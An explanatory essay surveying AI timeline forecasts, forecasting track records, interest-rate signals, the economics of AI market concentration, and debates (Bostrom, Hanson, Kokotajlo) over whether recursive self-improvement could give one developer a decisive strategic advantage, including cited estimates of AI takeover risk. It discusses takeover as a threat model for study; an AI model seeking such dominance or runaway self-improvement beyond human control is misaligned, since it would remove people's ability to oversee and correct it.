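They disagreed most about whether steady improvement would be enough. Those at frontier developers mostly thought it would, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new concepts. People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI. One PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

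The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and a network of AI safety researchers, so people who had given the subject little thought were unlikely to be included. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, made by one of the companies under discussion, sorted the transcripts into some of them.

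Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models for internal use once those models could do AI research. Public test scores would then lag behind the companies' best models, which could make outside forecasts less accurate.

### Who moved in the autumn of 2026

Paul Christiano's revision attracted the most attention. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Dwarkesh Podcast's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano*, described his timelines as relatively modest, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. In the later *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the chance of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

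His main reason is AI's recent progress in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said in a public lecture in November that he thought AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

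By 10 September, Christiano, who had long expected a fairly gradual take-off, was already warning of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026), so the October results can't be the whole explanation.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for similar reasons. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He cites METR's report, Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. Over the summer, the tenth of them who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000, though this measures usage rather than results.

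Patel's best argument is that mathematics and AI research define success differently. Mathematicians want new concepts, and he quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, which they can test. If so, solving well-defined problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. However, checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a training method may tie up thousands of chips. Patel's comparison is therefore weakest on computing power, where the evidence is also weakest.

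These revisions are not independent. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, helped Patel with the essay, and Patel then interviewed Christiano. The mathematician Olle Häggström had written a week earlier that enormous changes might well come within "months rather than years", and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* he cites the interview as further reason to think so. Mowshowitz thought many of the people updating should have changed their minds months before, because METR's report largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

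### Who did not move

Ege Erdil, co-author of the 2023 paper on explosive growth and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, still gives much later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's 27 November discussion with him and Kokotajlo, Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He doubts that software could improve by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and data, and puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

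Erdil's doubt is reasonable, since the measured returns to software research are near the threshold for a runaway. But the two men agreed that even his probability is high enough that society needs a plan. Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within about a year. By 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

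Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their forecast either, because it is about how fast organisations change, which METR's report barely covers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel accepts that today's models can't do all white-collar work, and had long argued that they are less productive because they learn poorly on the job. But his forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs.

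### What interest rates can reveal

Traders have a financial reason to be right. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect either explosive growth or a catastrophe. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

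In the standard economic model, the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings useless, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, δ at zero, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were certain of 22 per cent growth, which would fit a century of 2 per cent growth into a decade, the real interest rate would be 23 per cent.

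But nobody is certain, and that makes the test much weaker. Suppose people see some chance of 22 per cent growth for the next ten years and otherwise expect the usual 2 per cent. With the same values for ρ, δ and γ, the model gives these increases in the ten-year real rate.

| Chance of the boom | Increase in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.4 |

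A bigger boom would hardly change the top row, because a 10 per cent chance of a boom of any size can't add more than about 1.1 points. Savers would barely need a bond's payout in a boom, but they still value it in the 90 per cent of cases where nothing unusual happens.

During 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2 per cent above inflation, similar to the mid-2000s. This is good evidence that investors as a group thought explosive growth less likely than not, but not that they put the chance below 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would add 0.9 points to yields, and other things move them by more than that. Real yields rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mainly as central banks fought inflation. Government borrowing, ageing populations and the cost of building data centres also affect them.

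The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the boom. Someone who expected AI to take their job and enrich only the owners of AI companies would want to save more, which would push interest rates down.

Short-term interest rates would give a clearer signal of imminent catastrophe. Suppose a lender normally wants 2 per cent but sees a 10 per cent chance that repayment in a year will be worthless. The lender should ask for about 13 per cent (1.02 ÷ 0.9 = 1.13). If most investors came to fear takeover as much as Christiano does, and expected it to wipe out their savings, one-year rates would rise noticeably.

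### How earlier dates have fared

Early AI researchers expected human-level machines far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they couldn't.

The deadlines for Vinge's forecast (2005 to 2030) and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines (around 2029) have not yet passed. Kurzweil's more detailed predictions have done badly. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019, and they rated more than half strongly wrong (*Assessing Kurzweil Predictions About 2019*, 2020).

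In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and the predictions current in 2012 resembled ones that had already failed, so an expert's confidence in a date was then little reason to believe it.

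More recent errors on narrower questions have instead been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the past 18 months, including his own as a member of LEAP, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
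| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

The largest miss may be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. If the proof survives checking, which could take years, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

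Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Simon's errors and Todd's are easy to reconcile. People have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with a clear score, but historically they overestimated how close such success would bring machines to doing everything else. Deep Blue did what Simon and Newell had predicted for chess, but it couldn't do any other work. Today's models are far more general, so the old error may be smaller now, but the gap between models' benchmark results and their performance on real tasks at OpenAI and Google suggests it hasn't disappeared.

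### Calibration, selection and motives

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and AGI has no arrival date yet to check forecasts against. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts landed inside his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster by, and these aren't independent, since one surprise, such as better training for reasoning, could raise several scores at once.

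The AI Impacts medians have moved earlier in every round. If researchers had used all the evidence available each time, each revision would have been as likely to be later as earlier. The pattern might be due to chance or to different people answering, but it looks as though researchers have been slow to take account of new evidence. Their estimate of 2042 is therefore probably too late by their own standards, especially as they gave it almost two years ago.

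According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, and AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. This is a better record than their commercial interests would suggest. Even so, a company that needs to raise billions benefits when investors think a breakthrough is close, and one researcher told Field and colleagues that the laboratories have to show growth for that reason.

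Safety organisations and podcasters also gain money or attention from early forecasts, while academics can lose standing or funding by taking an intelligence explosion seriously, and writers whose audience values their scepticism have a reason to remain sceptical. A person's employer is a poor guide to their views. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants the industry to slow down, while Erdil works for Google DeepMind and expects full automation much later than Christiano does.

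### How wide should the distribution be?

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a wide forecast, with a 25 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. It leaves some probability on later dates partly to allow for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". It treats adoption separately, giving only an even chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them.

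For AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work, a range of about that width seems right, though slightly later because the event is harder to achieve. A reasonable forecast might give it a 10 per cent chance by early 2028, 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by the mid-2030s, and leave 20 per cent for dates after 2050. These numbers are a judgement. The chances for early dates reflect the fast progress of 2026 and the record of forecasters who expected slower progress than occurred. The chances for late dates reflect Simon's mistake of predicting too early, the unresolved questions about computing power, and experts whose median forecast is still around 2050. Christiano would consider the chances for early dates far too low.

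A forecast this wide is awkward to act on, but nobody has shown the knowledge needed to justify a narrower one. Mowshowitz concludes that a good plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and still work if it doesn't.

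## Is the AI market winner-take-all today?

A plan that works no matter when the singularity arrives still has to assume something about who will own the technology. We don't need a forecast to check whether one company takes nearly all the AI business today, because some sales figures for AI companies are already public.

A single look at the market can mislead, however. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite their account. To judge whether a winner will take all, we need to know what would keep a leader ahead, as well as who leads now.

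### Why some markets tip

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. He argued that a small difference in talent produces a large difference in income when two conditions hold. First, buyers can't make up for lower quality with quantity, since hearing several mediocre singers is not as good as hearing one great one. Second, the best performer can reach a huge audience at little extra cost, for example by making a recording.

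Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that winner-take-all contests had spread from sport and entertainment to many other occupations. They also thought that too many people enter these contests, because each entrant ignores how much their entry reduces everyone else's chances.

Digital platforms such as search engines and social networks tipped for further reasons, which Korinek and Vipra group into four:

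- **Scale and scope.** Building the product costs a lot, but serving another customer or adding another use costs little.
- **Network effects.** Each new user makes the product more valuable to the others.
- **Learning from users.** A service with more users collects more data and gets better faster.
- **Inertia.** People stay with what they already use.

Many platform markets went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few companies were left with monopoly profits. Fierce competition today is therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

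### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run, and customers want 2,500 trillion tokens over its commercial life. If one company serves the whole market, training adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens. If two companies each train such a model and split the market equally, training adds $4.

| Equal sellers | Training cost per million tokens | Running cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens | Total cost for all sellers |
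|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | $7.5 billion |
| 2 | $4 | $1 | $5 | $12.5 billion |
| 4 | $8 | $1 | $9 | $22.5 billion |

Economists call this a natural monopoly, because one seller can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

Two equal sellers would have to charge $5 to break even. But once they have trained their models, they can't recover the training money by not selling, and any price above $1 more than covers running costs. If one of them cut its price to $4.90 and won every customer, it would earn $9.75 billion above its running costs, almost twice what it spent on training. The other would then charge $4.80. If the models are identical and customers switch freely, the price falls to $1 and each company loses its entire $5 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A company that foresaw the price war would not train a competing model, which would leave the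 first company with a monopoly.

A company with a slightly better model can take the whole market and still lose money. Suppose every customer would pay 50 cents more per million tokens for one of the two models. Its owner can win all the sales by charging just under $1.50, but this earns only about $1.25 billion above running costs, leaving an overall loss of $3.75 billion. To break even, the owner would need an advantage worth $2 per million tokens.

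A short lead makes it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose sales are spread evenly over ten months, and after four months a free model of equal quality pushes the price down to $1. Even a company with no other competitor would then have to recover its training cost from the 1,000 trillion tokens it sells in the first four months, so it would have to charge $6 during those months instead of $3 throughout.

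The example assumes that each seller has enough chips for every customer. If each could serve only half the market, cutting the price would bring in no new customers, and both could keep charging more than $1.

### Which of these forces work on AI models?

The cost structure in the example resembles the real one. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and report that spending on frontier training had roughly tripled each year. If training costs kept rising and the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer and fewer sellers. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

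So far, revenue seems to have grown faster than training costs. Todd estimates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If the training cost in the example tripled while sales grew 4.7-fold, a sole seller's training cost would fall from $2 to about $1.30 per million tokens, leaving more room for a second seller. But higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, and training costs may also have started to grow faster.

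Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social networks, since one person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more useful to others. That could change if developers turned their chatbots into platforms for other companies' software. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2023 by letting people build custom versions of ChatGPT, and users soon built more than 100,000 of them.

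AI models improve somewhat by learning from users, but Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the company that is behind. If the first million conversations teach a model far more than the tenth million, the follower learns more from each new customer than the leader does. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market while varying the strength of this data feedback, to find the point at which a market with several competing sellers becomes a monopoly. Such a simulation can show that a tipping point exists in theory, but finding which side of it the real market is on would require measuring how much models learn from their users.

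Some customers switch between AI models more easily than others. People with one flat-rate subscription have little reason to pay for a second, and many never look for an alternative. Companies that buy tokens through an API can send each task to a different model, but they have to retest their software when they switch.

Rosen's two conditions are only partly met. Every answer from a model uses chips, whereas a singer's recording costs almost nothing to copy. For many everyday requests, a slightly worse model is also a good substitute. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra calculated from user ratings that the top model had about a 55 per cent chance of giving a better answer than the second, and a 58 per cent chance against the fourth. Few customers would pay much more for such a small advantage.

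Small differences in reliability between models could matter more as models take on longer tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish 37 per cent of such tasks, while one that is right 98 per cent of the time will finish only 13 per cent. Running the weaker model ten times doesn't make up the difference if nobody can tell which attempt worked. The developer of the best model could therefore charge disproportionately more for this kind of work.

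Korinek and Vipra add that using AI for AI research could favour whoever has the best model. That helps explain why Korinek, in *Neural Network Effects*, INET's summary of the paper, urged policymakers to prevent a "winner-take-all scenario", although the paper itself describes fierce competition.

### How long does a lead last?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, but Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for even four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

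This makes the contest between companies look more even than it was. In a later Epoch AI table of record-holders, one OpenAI model replaced another in eight of the 17 changes. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top model about 80 per cent of the time, Anthropic 15 per cent and Google 5 per cent. OpenAI's longest continuous lead lasted seven months. It often lost first place but usually regained it within weeks.

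Some of the changes in the lead may not be real. In the later table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June by 0.8 points. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI published in July, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, which is much more than either margin.

The winner-take-all claim depends more on whether customers followed the leader, and they did not. OpenAI held first place on the index from December 2025 to early June 2026, but Anthropic's revenue grew much faster during that time. Todd puts Anthropic's growth in the first three months of 2026 at an annual rate of 81-fold, which means its revenue tripled in that quarter. One likely reason is that the index averages many skills, while a company that wants a coding agent cares mainly about coding.

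### Followers and falling prices

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should keep its price close to the running cost. This limits what a leading developer can charge for tasks that open-weight models can also do. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

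The true lag is probably longer, because Epoch AI's test counts an open-weight model as having caught up if measurement error could plausibly explain the remaining gap. If catching up requires a higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate their gap with closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, though poor hosting by outside companies may explain some of the difference. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October.

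Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Because the lag is only four to eight months, last year's abilities become cheap. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, while also improving the model. Stanford University's AI Index found an even steeper fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

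But the newest abilities have not become cheap in the same way. Claude Mythos cost far more to use than its predecessor, and customers still wanted it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If so, Anthropic must keep moving customers to work the open models can't yet do, or give them other reasons to stay, such as reliability and support.

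### Who earns the money?

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 per cent. Google was second among developers with 7 per cent. Korinek and Vipra took these figures from an industry estimate of a market then worth only about $3 billion.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, and Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August. Press reports that month gave a figure of more than $40 billion for OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's share of the combined total about 60 per cent. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion. A rise that large in about six weeks would be surprising,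 so the reports may have counted different things.

None of these figures is audited. Annual recurring revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it can be much higher than a fast-growing company's revenue over the past year. If monthly sales quadruple at a steady rate over a year, actual revenue for that year is only a little over half of the annual recurring revenue at the end of it. The comparison also leaves out Google, because outsiders can't separate Gemini's revenue from the rest of the company's. Exact market shares for late 2026 would therefore be guesses.

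Even so, the change since 2023 is too large for accounting differences to explain. A company that was a minor seller at the end of 2023 caught up with the market leader in less than three years, which would be very hard in a market that had already tipped.

### What competition authorities worry about

Competition authorities have been more concerned about what developers need to build and sell models than about the models themselves. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission pointed to uneven control of data, skilled staff and computing power. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies that control essential inputs could restrict access to them, that companies already strong in consumer or business markets could use that position to distort competition in AI, and that partnerships between the largest companies could extend their power. In July 2024, both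 authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement with the US Department of Justice and the European Commission.

These were warnings, not findings that anyone had broken the law. The FTC's staff gave more detail in January 2025 after studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and that the partners gained rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the partners sensitive information about the technology.

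Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI while building competing models. That danger has receded. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger. Later that year, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply it with cloud computing. A fast-growing developer can evidently get cloud providers to compete for its business, though a small developer may not be able to.

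### One winner, a few sellers or a commodity?

AI companies can face strong competition at one stage of production and almost none at another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) therefore treats hardware such as chips, infrastructure such as data centres, and models as separate layers. Citing the economist Carl Shapiro, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a high market share in one layer doesn't prove market power. A company may have won its customers by being efficient, and its share depends on how the market is defined.

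The chip market comes closest to having a single winner. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. That figure overstates Nvidia's dominance because it leaves out the specialised chips that Google designs for itself and that Anthropic also uses. But Nvidia's revenue is clearly that of a winner. It reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026, almost as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in a year.

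Nvidia's position also fits the theory better than any model developer's. Its chips are expensive to design, and many programmers have built their work around its CUDA software, which makes it hard to switch to other chips. Several companies that make chips or chip-making equipment are close to monopolies too. The main threat to Nvidia comes from its largest customers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft are developing their own AI chips.

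Cloud computing has a few large sellers. In July 2025, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched providers each year. Those figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI. The cost of building data centres makes entry difficult. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

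Owners of computing power have gained from the shortage of chips. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, but rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. The shortage may protect model developers from the price war in the invented example, because no developer has enough chips to take all its competitors' customers. But it also means that part of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that own or make the chips. Todd thinks rental prices could eventually rise towards the wages of the office workers AI replaces. That would require very capable AI and a lasting shortage.

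A few large companies sell frontier models, while models several months behind the frontier are close to a commodity. A newcomer with enough money can still reach the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. Smaller companies have found it harder to stay independent. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Two other small developers made similar deals, Adept with Amazon and Character.ai with Google. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in all three deals. If those costs rise faster than sales, the number of frontier developers could fall to one or two. So far, frontier developers' revenue has grown quickly enough to support several of them.

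AI applications have no overall winner, partly because they don't form a single market. A lawyer's research tool doesn't compete with a coding agent, even if both run on the same model. Entry is cheap because a company can build an application without training its own model. But model developers can copy successful applications or charge the companies behind them more to use their models.

The strongest companies in this layer may be those that already have customers. Microsoft and Google have added AI to office software that people use every day, so they can sell AI without having the best model. At the end of 2023, Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, earned about three-quarters as much from generative AI as OpenAI did.

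## Would self-improving AI give one developer a lasting lead, and what market would follow?

Today a developer can trail the best AI model by three months and still find customers. If AI research became much faster, a three-month gap would represent far more progress, and companies that far behind might not survive. The amount of additional progress depends on the shape of the growth curve.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

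Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and follow the same curve, but one started three months earlier and neither learns from the other. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is at four points in time, assuming the first doubling takes six months. As before, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

| Months until the leader's r = 2 curve reaches its limit | r = 0.7 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 |
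|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.41 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 16 |

With exponential growth, efficiency doubles every six months, so a three-month lead keeps the leader's efficiency at 1.41 times the follower's. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, so three months cover less and less of a doubling. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's falls to about 1.1 after five years and keeps shrinking towards 1. When r is 2, a developer with m months left before the limit has efficiency proportional to 1/m². The follower has m + 3 months left when the leader has m, so the ratio is ((m + 3)/m)².

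In every column, the follower reaches each level of efficiency exactly three months after the leader, so the lead in time stays the same. A sixteenfold advantage therefore lasts only if the leader can use it, within a few months, to do something the follower can't later undo.

A minimum time between AI generations delays the growth of the leader's advantage but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the earlier example where r is 2 but a better system joins the research only every three months, a developer three months ahead is always one generation ahead. Its advantage is 1.7-fold after 18 months, fourfold after 30 and about 17-fold after 36. The advantage stops growing if every generation improves on the last by the same factor. If each generation took a month and doubled efficiency, a three-month lead would give a constant eightfold advantage.

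In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress slows as software nears its limits. The leader would slow first, and a follower heading for the same limit would close the gap.

A developer's lead probably doesn't widen by itself yet. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the feedback from self-improvement is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could get much better at the well-defined tasks of AI research without improving as much at work that customers pay for. A developer with a large lead in the laboratory would then have a smaller lead in the market.

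### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get a decisive strategic advantage and so dominate the world. His answer, as summarised in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), depends mainly on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anybody else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

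Bostrom's most useful example lies between these extremes. The passage to superintelligence takes a year, and one project is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. The two projects overlap, but most of the progress comes at the end, as in the r = 2 column of the table.

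Bostrom looked to the Cold War for examples of typical leads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States, while the gap in putting a person into space was about one month. He also thought that an AI project could keep its secrets better than a human organisation, because its workers would have no grievances that a rival could exploit. A follower that fell too far behind might not understand what it was trying to copy.

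The atomic bomb also shows how hard it is to say when a lead is decisive. Readers of Grace's post argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had the bomb. One thought the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities faster than the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the first few bombs might not have reached their targets.

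Grace adds that AI could do more than all of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage. If thousands of firms and governments each controlled their own copies, no single actor could use the combined power.

### Hanson's reply

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom. He accepted that AI might eventually speed up growth greatly, but doubted that one small project could improve its software faster than the rest of the world combined. Outsiders would have useful AI too, so the feedback would also speed up their work. A project that kept its inventions to itself could stop others from building on them, but it would lose the revenue from selling them.

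Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, each needing its own improvements. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that innovation mostly comes in small steps, and that citation counts show no academic field advancing mainly through a few very influential papers. He wrote in his 2023 essay, *What are reasonable AI fears*, that powerful technologies rarely stay secret inside one project for long.

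Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces 15 arguments about an intelligence explosion from Hanson's book. Hanson argues, for example, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that the overall design of AI systems has mattered only modestly. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited support him less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

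The history of language models supports Hanson's view of competition better than his view of intelligence. Developers did not have to build thousands of skills separately, because one training process produced many of them at once. But no company kept the method to itself, and many now sell models that would have been the best in the world two years ago.

In a reply that Grace included in her post, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. A developer that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same equivalent of $10 trillion, so the growth of AI companies has closed much of the gap that made Bostrom's small project implausible. Christiano also thought that a very successful company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone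 else's.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, believed in 2019 that one actor could win a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI took years to transform the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew his central argument for this because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

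For example, if a leader has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, and the rest of the world finds 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rest of the world then starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 such ideas.

If every developer works alone and in secret, the leader's new ideas all come from its own work. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public work, faster progress shortens its lead dramatically.

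Shorter leads might still be enough. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30-year lead in technology could be decisive during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might suffice if AI changed the world 10 to 100 times as fast. Faster progress would then shrink both the lead a company has and the lead it needs, but its share of all progress would remain important. He thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get a decisive advantage.

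Secrecy may also weaken the explosion that is supposed to give the leader its power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a network of developers in which each one's improvements raise its own later productivity and, to some extent, that of the others. As an invented example, suppose there are three developers, and one unit of improvement at any of them leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.25 at each of the other two. No developer could sustain an explosion alone, because 0.6 is less than 1, but the three could sustain one together, because each unit leads to 1.1 more across the network (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25). The paper's own settings are also only illustrative, but the model shows that a runaway is possible without a winner. It also implies that a developer that cuts itself off from the others could lose the acceleration it was trying to keep for itself.

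### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

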